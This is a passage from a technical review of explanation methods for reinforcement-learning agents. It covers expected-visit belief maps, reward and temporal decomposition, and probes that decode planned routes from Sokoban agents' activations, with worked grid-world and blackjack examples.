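A map of only these three counts would be consistent and have just 9,000 entries, but it would contain no information about where the taxi goes.

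Separate counts also don't show whether two concepts occur together, such as having the passenger on board and being at the destination. Treating each combination as its own concept solves this, but K yes-or-no concepts have 2ᴷ combinations, so 20 concepts become about a million.

When a trained classifier detects the concepts, its mistakes add up over the row. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real pins and wrongly reports one in 1% of other positions. At γ = 0.9, a row contains 10 discounted visits in total. If 0.05 of a visit is to positions with a pin, the detector reports 0.045 real visits and about 0.1 false ones, which together are nearly three times the true number. False reports can therefore outnumber real ones for rare events, which are often the events people most want to know about.

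Choosing concepts by hand also takes an expert who knows the environment. A program can replace the expert by detecting symmetries and counting equivalent states together. Merging states can even remove an ambiguity. In the earlier example, where the routes from u through s₁ and s₂ are equally good, the two states are mirror images, so a map based on symmetry counts them as one. That count is 0.81 however the agent breaks the tie. But the symmetry holds only for the dynamics and rewards in the model. If s₁ is a crowded corridor and s₂ an empty one, and the reward ignores the difference, the merged count doesn't show which corridor the agent will use.

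## Using expected visits to explain what an agent does

Expected visits show where an agent expects to go after taking an action, and how that would change if it took a different one. They don't show which features of the current situation led to the choice. For that, there are other methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) divides explanations of single actions into those based on feature importance (54 works) and those based on expected outcomes (31 works).

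The answer to the first question is a row of the belief map H. One reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper asked why future states should explain more than future actions. Yau and colleagues replied that in the taxi environment, counting states shows the car's route, whereas counting actions would show only how often it drives in each direction.

### Subtracting one row from another

To answer the second question, Yau and colleagues subtract the row for one action from the row for another:

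G(s, a, b) = H(s, a) − H(s, b)

A positive entry in G means that the agent expects to visit that pair more after a than after b. If H is consistent with the Q-values, multiplying each entry by its reward and summing the products gives Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), so each product shows how much its pair contributes to the difference in value between the two actions.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the top left cell of this grid:

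| Start | Puddle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |

Acting in the puddle costs 1, acting in the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and there are no other rewards. The agent can go right and reach the goal through the puddle in two moves, or go down and reach it along the bottom row in four. At γ = 0.9, if it follows the best policy after the first move, the visits are:

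| Cell | After "right" | After "down" | Difference | Reward | Difference × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puddle | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Goal | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 10 | 1.539 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.729 | −0.729 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.639, which is the gap between the Q-values of 7.2 for going right and 6.561 for going down. The agent goes right because reaching the goal sooner is worth 1.539, more than the 0.9 it loses in the puddle. The bottom row accounts for most of the difference in visits but none of the gap in value.

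The agent is certain to reach the goal either way. The difference of 0.154 in the goal's entry arises only because the agent arrives two moves earlier and the discount gives earlier visits more weight. The same effect confused a reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper, who asked why a contrastive taxi map highlighted cells that the car would visit after either action.

If the penalty for entering the puddle were 1.71 instead of 1, the two Q-values would be equal, but the differences in visits would stay the same. The map would still show that the two actions lead along different routes, which nobody could tell from the Q-values alone.

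### Contrasts in taxi, blackjack and cartpole

Yau and colleagues compared the best and second-best actions at several points of a journey in the taxi environment. They mapped the states the agent would visit more after each action, and the overlap between the two. At one point the actions were tied, and the maps showed two separate, equally good routes. At another, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

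They scaled the maps to values between 0 and 1 before comparing them. If this means dividing each map by its own largest entry, it can distort the comparison and make a wasted move look like a change of destination. Suppose the agent in the grid above bumps into the top wall, stays in the start cell and then goes right. It makes 1.9 visits to the start, 0.81 to the puddle and 0.729 to the goal. Compared with going right at once, it loses only 0.09 visits to the puddle and 0.081 to the goal. After scaling, these differences grow to 0.47 and 0.43. Multiplying them by the rewards then gives a gap of 3.79 instead of the correct 0.72.

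The blackjack contrasts agree with the rules of the game. With a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map shows that hitting leads to a range of better hands, while sticking leads to more losses. One more card can't take a hand of 10 over 21, and a player who sticks on 10 wins only if the dealer goes bust. With 17 against a 9, the map shows that hitting leads to more losses, because nine of the thirteen card values would take the player over 21.

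For cartpole, the supplement compares the two actions in the same state for two agents. The agent trained with Monte Carlo control prefers to push right, and its map suggests that pushing left risks drifting towards the edges. The Q-learning agent prefers to push left, and its map suggests that pushing right risks failure. Both maps may be correct, because each depends on the later actions its own agent would choose. But either explanation would sound sensible to someone who saw only that one, so making intuitive sense is weak evidence that a map is right.

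### Why not simulate the agent?

With a simulator, an observer can force the agent to take an action, let it continue with its own policy and record which states it visits. A reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper called this "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the belief map adds.

One example is a blackjack agent deliberately trained badly on a small, biased set of stored experience. The agent came to expect that hitting on 15 always leads to 20. In the real game, this happens one time in thirteen, and the player goes bust seven times in thirteen. A simulation shows the real results, but not that the agent expected something different.

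The published paper contains a similar example, in which the player has 7 and the dealer shows a 5. Yau and colleagues trained the agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it learned to stick too early. Simulating the agent shows that it sticks early, and the belief map also shows that it does so because it overestimates how often it will go bust after hitting.

The reviewers disagreed about how much this proves. One raised their score and asked for the example to go into the main paper. The reviewer who had made the objection replied that Yau and colleagues had shown only that such cases can be engineered. This reviewer thought the problem probably does matter in realistic settings, but that more experiments would be needed to show it. The criticism is fair, since the paper doesn't measure how often belief maps and simulations disagree for agents that weren't deliberately mistrained.

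The same reviewer also pointed out that an observer could build a model from the agent's data and simulate the agent in it. For the mistrained blackjack agent, this would give nearly the same answer as the belief map. Once Q-learning on a fixed set of records has converged, the belief map shows the visits the greedy policy would make in a world with the frequencies in those records, provided no actions tie. Anyone who still has the records can simulate that world after training.

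The belief map is therefore most useful when the records are gone or learning hasn't settled. Many agents overwrite all but their most recent experience, so the records left after training may not explain values learned earlier. A complete training log would also preserve this information, but it can take more space than the map.

To predict where the agent will go, one should simulate it in the environment where it will act or learn its true expected visits M, but finding out why it overvalues an action requires the map or the records. The map can also be used when the agent can't be run, either because there is no simulator or because trying a bad action in the real environment would be dangerous.

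An observer who has both H and M for the same greedy policy can subtract them. Multiplying the difference by the rewards gives

Σ_y [H(x, y) − M(x, y)] R(y) = Q(x) − Q_true(x)

where Q_true is the real value of the policy. This breaks down the error in a Q-value by state. In the earlier chain where "go" works half the time but succeeded in eight of ten records, the agent expects 7.90 visits to the goal and really makes 7.36. The difference of 0.54 is the whole error in its Q-value. The agent also expects 0.60 fewer visits to the start than it really makes, which shows that the error comes from underestimating how often "go" fails.

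### Is "intention" the right word?

Yau and colleagues describe the belief map as showing the agent's intention. They chose this approach partly because people often explain actions by referring to intentions. They cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations do so.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) defines intention more strictly, as being about a state of affairs that the agent aims for and is committed to. Expected visits don't establish either the aim or the commitment. In the grid, the agent that goes right makes 0.9 visits to the puddle and only 0.81 to the goal. Apart from the start, the puddle has the largest entry in the agent's row, even though the agent would avoid it if it could do so without losing reward elsewhere.

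Multiplying the visits by the rewards separates the goal from the puddle, but the cells without rewards then become zero. An agent that takes the bottom row does so to reach the goal, and most people would say that it intends to go that way. To distinguish a means from a side effect, one would have to change the environment, for example by opening a shortcut to the goal and seeing whether the agent still uses the bottom row. Blocking a route would show whether the agent is pursuing the goal or only following a habitual path.

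Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues test hypotheses about an agent's intentions. They observe the agent, simplify its states into readable descriptions, and build a graph with the probability of each action and next state. The user proposes something the agent may want, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the behaviour supports this. A commitment setting balances the reliability of the explanations against how much of the behaviour they make understandable. The method needs neither Q-values nor training records, but because it relies on observed behaviour, it can't reveal that an agent expected something that never happens.

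Mistaking an expectation for an intention could have practical consequences. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong attribution could lead people to "correct" an agent in harmful ways, or to wrongly assign responsibility for an accident. They say their proofs rule out wrong attributions for tabular Q-learning, but the proofs only guarantee that the visits account for the Q-values. The proofs don't show which of those visits the agent was aiming for, so "expected outcomes" is a more accurate name for what the map contains.

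### Showing one likely future

Other methods also explain an agent's behavior through future outcomes, but they keep different information about those outcomes. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) compare whole sequences of events. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes their method as finding the most likely sequence under the agent's policy and the most likely sequence under a policy that matches what the user expected. In the grid, the first sequence would be start, puddle, goal, and the second might follow the bottom row.

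A row of expected visits loses the order of events that a sequence preserves. Saulières nonetheless lists the belief map among the explanations that describe sequences.

Ruggeri and colleagues criticise the method of van der Waa and colleagues because it needs a model of the environment and shows only the most likely future. Suppose a taxi has to make eight moves, each of which fails 10% of the time because of traffic. The most likely sequence has no failures, but it happens in only 43% of runs. A user who sees only this sequence won't learn that delays are more likely than not.

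### Separating the kinds of reward

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value by type of reward. Erwig and colleagues (2018) and Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) used it to explain agents' choices. In the grid, going right would have a value of −0.9 for puddles and 8.1 for goals, while going down would have 0 for puddles and 6.561 for goals. Saulières explains that users can compare two actions by the difference in each component, and mentions a more compact version of this comparison. Eight of the ten reward-based methods in the survey use reward decomposition.

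If r_k contains only rewards of type k, the Q-value for that type is M r_k, so a full map of expected visits can produce a reward decomposition for any division of the rewards. But a decomposition isn't enough to recover the expected visits. If the grid had two puddles with the same penalty, the decomposition would give the total loss from puddles but not which one the agent expects to cross.

In return, the method needs much less memory. With three types of reward, it stores three numbers for each state-action pair instead of a row of expected visits. The components add up to the agent's Q-value only if they all use the next action that is best for the total reward, as the belief map does.

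### Separating rewards by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the Q-value by when the rewards arrive. They give the example of a drone that can go up to collect a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down to collect four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, splits these into the discounted rewards at each step:

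| Direction | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

For each action, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for the total expected reward after that. To build the training target, the learner multiplies the outputs for the best action in the next state by γ and shifts them one place later in the list. It then puts the reward just observed in first place and adds the last two numbers together. The learner computes a separate error for each output. When Towers and colleagues trained only on the total, the outputs did not converge to the correct decomposition, because many different lists have the same sum.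 The method can look further ahead with the same number of outputs by grouping several steps together, but this makes the timing less precise.

The method can be applied to already trained agents, but this takes further training. Towers and colleagues started with agents for three Atari games and trained new networks to imitate them while learning the decomposition. This took a million training steps on stored experience and four million steps in the game. The new agents scored about as well as the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example) and ran about 10% fewer steps per second. However, the explanations describe the new agents, which may choose differently from the originals between actions of nearly equal value, even if their scores and Q-values are similar.

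In Space Invaders, the decomposition showed that the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. It gave a high probability to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, while its prediction of a fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. Training caps rewards at 1, so the expected reward at each step is also the probability of receiving a reward.

Towers and colleagues also compared firing with doing nothing in Seaquest, a submarine game. Firing brought a reward a little sooner than doing nothing, but after that the expected rewards were the same. A user can therefore see that the choice hardly matters in the long run.

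According to the temporal reward decomposition paper, nobody has shown that explanations based on states, such as the belief map, scale to complex environments. Temporal reward decomposition avoids this problem by leaving out states. As a result, a user can see, for example, that the agent expects to score a point in six steps, but not where the agent will be or what it will do to score.

### Separating events by time

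Temporal policy decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, can also estimate the probability of an outcome 0, 1, 2 and more steps ahead. The user chooses the outcomes, such as picking up a passenger or running out of fuel.

It does this by learning values with a fixed horizon. Let F_h(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of an outcome o over the first h steps, with F₀ = 0. After a transition to s′, with a′ the next action under the policy to be explained, the update is

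F_h(s, a) ← F_h(s, a) + α [ o + γ F_h₋₁(s′, a′) − F_h(s, a) ]

and the expected outcome exactly h steps ahead is

[ F_h₊₁(s, a) − F_h(s, a) ] / γʰ

The division can magnify errors. If each F can be wrong by up to 0.01, the estimate for 30 steps ahead can be wrong by up to 0.47 at γ = 0.9. Because the horizon is finite, the learner can use γ = 1 for these values, which limits the error to 0.02.

If the outcome is a visit to a particular pair y, M(x, y) is the sum over all steps h of the outcome's probability at step h multiplied by γʰ. The method therefore keeps timing information that expected visits combine into one number. The storage it needs depends on how many events and steps the user asks for. Tracking six events over 30 steps takes 180 numbers for each state-action pair, but tracking every state over 30 steps would take 30 times as much space as a map of expected visits by state.

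Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and fails 10% of the time, and running out of fuel brings a penalty of 100. They compared two situations that differed only in the amount of fuel. With 10 units, the agent planned to pick up the passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, it planned to refuel first, and expected to pick up the passenger only after about 18 steps.

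We can check whether this is sensible, because the trip takes eight moves. Without refuelling, the taxi would run out of fuel about 7% of the time with 10 units and 23% with 9. Having one unit less adds about 16 points to the expected penalty, before discounting. A map of visits by location would show that the agent goes to the petrol station more often with 9 units, but the timing of the visits also shows that it refuels before picking up the passenger.

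In another example, the best action led to a quick delivery but had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The alternative, refueling first, took longer and had a comparable predicted risk. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers use such findings to adjust the rewards, for example by increasing the penalty for running out of fuel.

They also measured the errors in the predicted probabilities against exact values. Typical errors were between about 0.002 and 0.024, depending on the event, but the largest were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. Contrastive explanations need predictions for both kinds of action, so a few explanations could be seriously misleading even though the average error is low.

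For the choice in the grid, the methods would give a user the following information:

| Explanation | After "right" | After "down" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected visits | Puddle 0.9, goal 0.81 | Bottom row 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, goal 0.656 | Order, and whether a low figure means unlikely or far away |
| Most likely sequence | Start, puddle, goal | Start, bottom left, bottom middle, bottom right, goal | Every other possible future |
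| Reward decomposition | Puddles −0.9, goals 8.1 | Puddles 0, goals 6.561 | Timing, and places without rewards |
| Temporal reward decomposition | 0, −0.9, 8.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6.561 | Kinds of reward, and places |
| Temporal policy decomposition for "puddle" and "goal" | Puddle at step 1, goal at step 2 | Goal at step 4 | Anything the user didn't ask about |

### Tests with users

Few of these methods have been tested on people. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Yau and colleagues, Ruggeri and colleagues, and Towers and colleagues all present examples that they interpret themselves.

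The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) reports two user surveys. The first tested videos that explain an agent's decision by showing what happened after similar decisions in its past. Participants rated these videos, compared them with other explanations of agents playing Atari games, and preferred them to the baselines.

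The second survey measured what users learned. One hundred participants saw explanations of decisions by Ms. Pacman agents with different goals, and had to identify each agent's goal from four options. There were four kinds of explanation: videos of similar past decisions, a summary of the agent's expected future rewards written by a language model, a saliency map, and a description of the best action. Towers calls the first two temporal explanations because they show what may happen after the decision. Participants preferred these two, which were also significantly more effective for identifying the goals.

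This is evidence that information about the future helps people understand an agent, but none of the explanations was a map of expected visits. The agents had different goals, so a summary of expected rewards suited the task well. A map of visits might be less useful for identifying goals because it also includes every place the agent passes through on the way.

A reviewer asked Yau and colleagues for evidence that their maps are useful to the intended audience. They replied that the maps were for practitioners trying to understand their agents, and that a user study comparing the maps with another kind of explanation would only show which information was more relevant to the chosen task. That is a good reason to test several tasks, but a user study is still needed.

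A suitable test could build on the mistrained blackjack agent. Practitioners could receive several agents with faults in their training data and try to find the faults, using simulations either alone or with belief maps. Including agents whose faults arose by accident would also address the reviewer's objection that one engineered case provides little evidence about practice.

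## Reading expected future states from a network's activations

The proof of Yau and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the values an agent outputs, and P-learning also uses only outputs. But a neural network computes its outputs from hidden activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input. These may hold more information than the outputs, since a network could represent a whole route internally and still output a single number.

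### Linear probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from any activations that describe the input.

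To train a probe for future states, a researcher runs the agent, records its activations at every step, and labels each step with the states the agent visits later in the episode. The usual baseline is a similar probe that receives the raw observation. If the baseline predicts future states equally well, the activations add nothing to what a probe can learn from the observation.

A linear probe can also succeed for a trivial reason if its training covers every state. The three-state chain has four state-action pairs. If a network's activations for these pairs are linearly independent, a linear probe can reproduce any 4 × 4 matrix exactly, including the true M and the M of the rival environment that skips the hallway. This works even for an untrained network with random weights, because all the information about visits comes from the labels. A meaningful test must therefore use situations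 that were not in the probe's training data.

A probe's success in new situations shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose an agent always drives to the nearest charging station. A probe that finds the nearest station from the activations will predict where the agent goes, even if the network chooses its actions using other activations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, follow Li and colleagues (2023) in requiring a further test, in which the researcher edits the activations to change the probe's prediction and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

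### Planned routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers and carries activations over from one move to the next. Each layer keeps 32 main activations for every square of the grid, and the network updates them in three "ticks" before each move. The network outputs action probabilities and one value for the current state, not Q-values.

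Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels:

- The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The smallest probes received only the 32 activations for the square in question. With five possible answers, such a probe has 160 weights. The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses for each answer and then gives all five answers equal weight. Averaging their published scores for the second layer gives:

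| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The gap is large, but the baseline is weak because the observation of one square shows only what is on it now, such as a wall or a box, while the activations for that square combine information from across the board. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter control. The study comes closest to this with probes trained at 50 points early in the agent's training. Their scores rose as the agent began to benefit from extra computation time, so the network's design alone doesn't explain the scores.

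The probes also worked when the label was whether the agent would visit the square again, which is the closest of these labels to expected visits. They scored only slightly higher on this label than on the directions. But probes that used a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only a little better than their baseline. The activations seem to show which squares the agent will visit, but not directly in what order.

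The decoded routes change while the network computes. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the predictions became more accurate. In one level, the first decoded route had the agent push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the decoded route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. The routes also changed when the researchers added a wall across them, but when they removed a wall, the network sometimes missed the shortcut this opened.

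Complete box routes even appeared in levels without the agent, where nothing could push a box, so the activations there can't be a forecast. They fit better with a procedure that connects boxes to targets wherever they appear.

### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses these activations, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. They tried to make the agent choose the long route. At each step they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route.

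Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels where the routes were its own, and in 56% to 81% of levels where they were for a box. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in about 30% of levels with agent routes, with huge variation between vectors, and in 4% to 32% of levels with box routes. The results for the agent's own routes are therefore weaker evidence than a 99% success rate suggests, but they are still clearly better than the results for random vectors.

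The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used a separately trained DRC and a harder test. They edited one square at a time, in standard levels that require long-term planning. To make a given answer more likely, they changed the activations h just enough to raise its score to a chosen level α:

h ← h + w · max(0, α − w · h) / ‖w‖²

where w contains the probe's weights for that answer. They then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. The best-case figure below counts an edit as successful if any alternative worked without obviously getting a box stuck.

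| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing the activations with it rarely changes what the agent does. The box-direction probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and it is the only probe for which editing the activations strongly affects behaviour.

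The low figure for the agent's own directions may not contradict the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues reported, because they edited several squares, repeated the edits at every step, and chose levels with only two routes. A single edit leaves the rest of the planned route in place, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some edits may fail because they conflict with it. When the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better route.

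### Channels that hold the route

A probe may also put weight on activations that only correlate with the ones the network uses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) avoided this by inspecting the network directly. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move right.

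Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the probe's best result. Editing the agent-movement channels changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers explain that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they did not exclude cases where it was. In another test, they erased what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

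The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the image activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy an activation to the neighbouring square. One set extends routes forwards from boxes and another extends them backwards from targets. If each end grows by one square at a time, a gap of eight squares closes in four rounds instead of eight.
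3. Weaker weights pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight ahead.
4. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels spread back along the route. This erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
5. Where two directions compete on a square, each reduces the other's activation until the stronger one wins.

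The researchers checked the fourth stage by changing the negative activations at a wall to positive ones. The network then extended the route straight through the wall. They also found the extension kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

The fifth stage chooses between routes of equal value. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, but the weights slightly favour "down", and the route that started with "down" soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes remained active.

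### How a route differs from expected visits

A decoded route doesn't show when or how often the agent will visit each square. Both DRC agents were trained with γ = 0.97, so a visit 5 moves ahead counts for 0.86 and one 50 moves ahead for 0.22. The probe gives both squares the same kind of label, and it gives the same label to a square the agent will cross once and one it will cross four times. The path channels add some rough timing, because some predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others predict later ones. But Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) find that activation strength doesn't appear to fall with distance, whereas discounted visits would.

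An observer who knows the rules could follow the arrows from square to square and count the moves, but errors would soon break the route. The one-square probe on the second layer finds about 83% of the agent's future directions, so a route over 10 squares has on average 1.7 wrong or missing arrows. Routes that cross themselves are also ambiguous.

A state of the decision process includes the positions of the agent and all the boxes, so a single square is not a state. An 8 × 8 board without walls has about 38 million such states. Reading two labels for each of 64 squares is closer to finding out which concepts will apply in the future than to recovering a row of M, and it doesn't show where the boxes will be when the agent reaches a given square.

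The two differ most in how they treat chance. Sokoban is deterministic, and the trained agent of Bush and colleagues always takes its highest-scoring action, so whether it will visit a square is already determined. If a probe assigns a visit a probability of 0.3, this reflects imperfect decoding. In an environment with random transitions, the agent may really have a 30% chance of reaching a state, and the Sokoban studies don't show whether a network's activations would contain that number.

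The evidence from other agents is limited. Bush and colleagues found similar results in two DRCs of other sizes and in a ResNet, a network that carries nothing over between moves. In the 2024 study, the box-direction probe scored 84.5% on a different ResNet. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They found little sign in its activations of a route for the rest of the episode, but could decode some of the squares the agent would visit within 16 steps. They call these results very preliminary and say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

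Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case because its squares match positions in the network, and its boxes and targets are obvious places to start and end a route. Each level has a new layout, so the network has to work out a route every time. A value network trained in one fixed environment may not need to. In the earlier example, state x has the same Q-value whether it leads to A or to an even chance of B and C, so the network can output 0.9 in both cases without representing the next state.

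### What a direct test would have to show

None of the three Sokoban studies tries to decode a successor representation from a value network. A convincing attempt would need environments that have random transitions and are small enough to calculate M exactly. The researcher would train the network on many layouts and test the probe on new ones. For each starting pair, the probe would have to estimate the expected discounted number of visits to every state. These estimates should be close to the entries of M and add up to about 1/(1 − γ).

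The baselines should include probes on the observation, on the Q-values and on the activations of an untrained network. Some test layouts should have identical Q-values but different visits. A probe that receives only the Q-values cannot distinguish these layouts, so testing on them would show whether the activations add information beyond the Q-values.

The equation Q = M r gives a precise test of whether the network uses the visits that the probe decodes. If an edit changes the decoded visits to one pair y by δ and leaves the others unchanged, the Q-value should change by δ R(y). In the grid with the puddle, removing the 0.9 visits to the puddle from the activations for "right" should raise the Q-value of "right" from 7.2 to 8.1. Changing the visits to a cell with no reward should not change the Q-value.

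Even a probe that passed these tests might not reveal mistaken expectations, because its training labels are what really happens, whatever the agent expected. A researcher could test for this with the mistrained blackjack agent by training the probe only on hands where the agent's belief map and a simulation agree, then testing it on hands where they differ. If the agent overestimates how often it will go bust after hitting, a probe that reads its expectations should output the inflated figure from the belief map, not the true one from the simulation.
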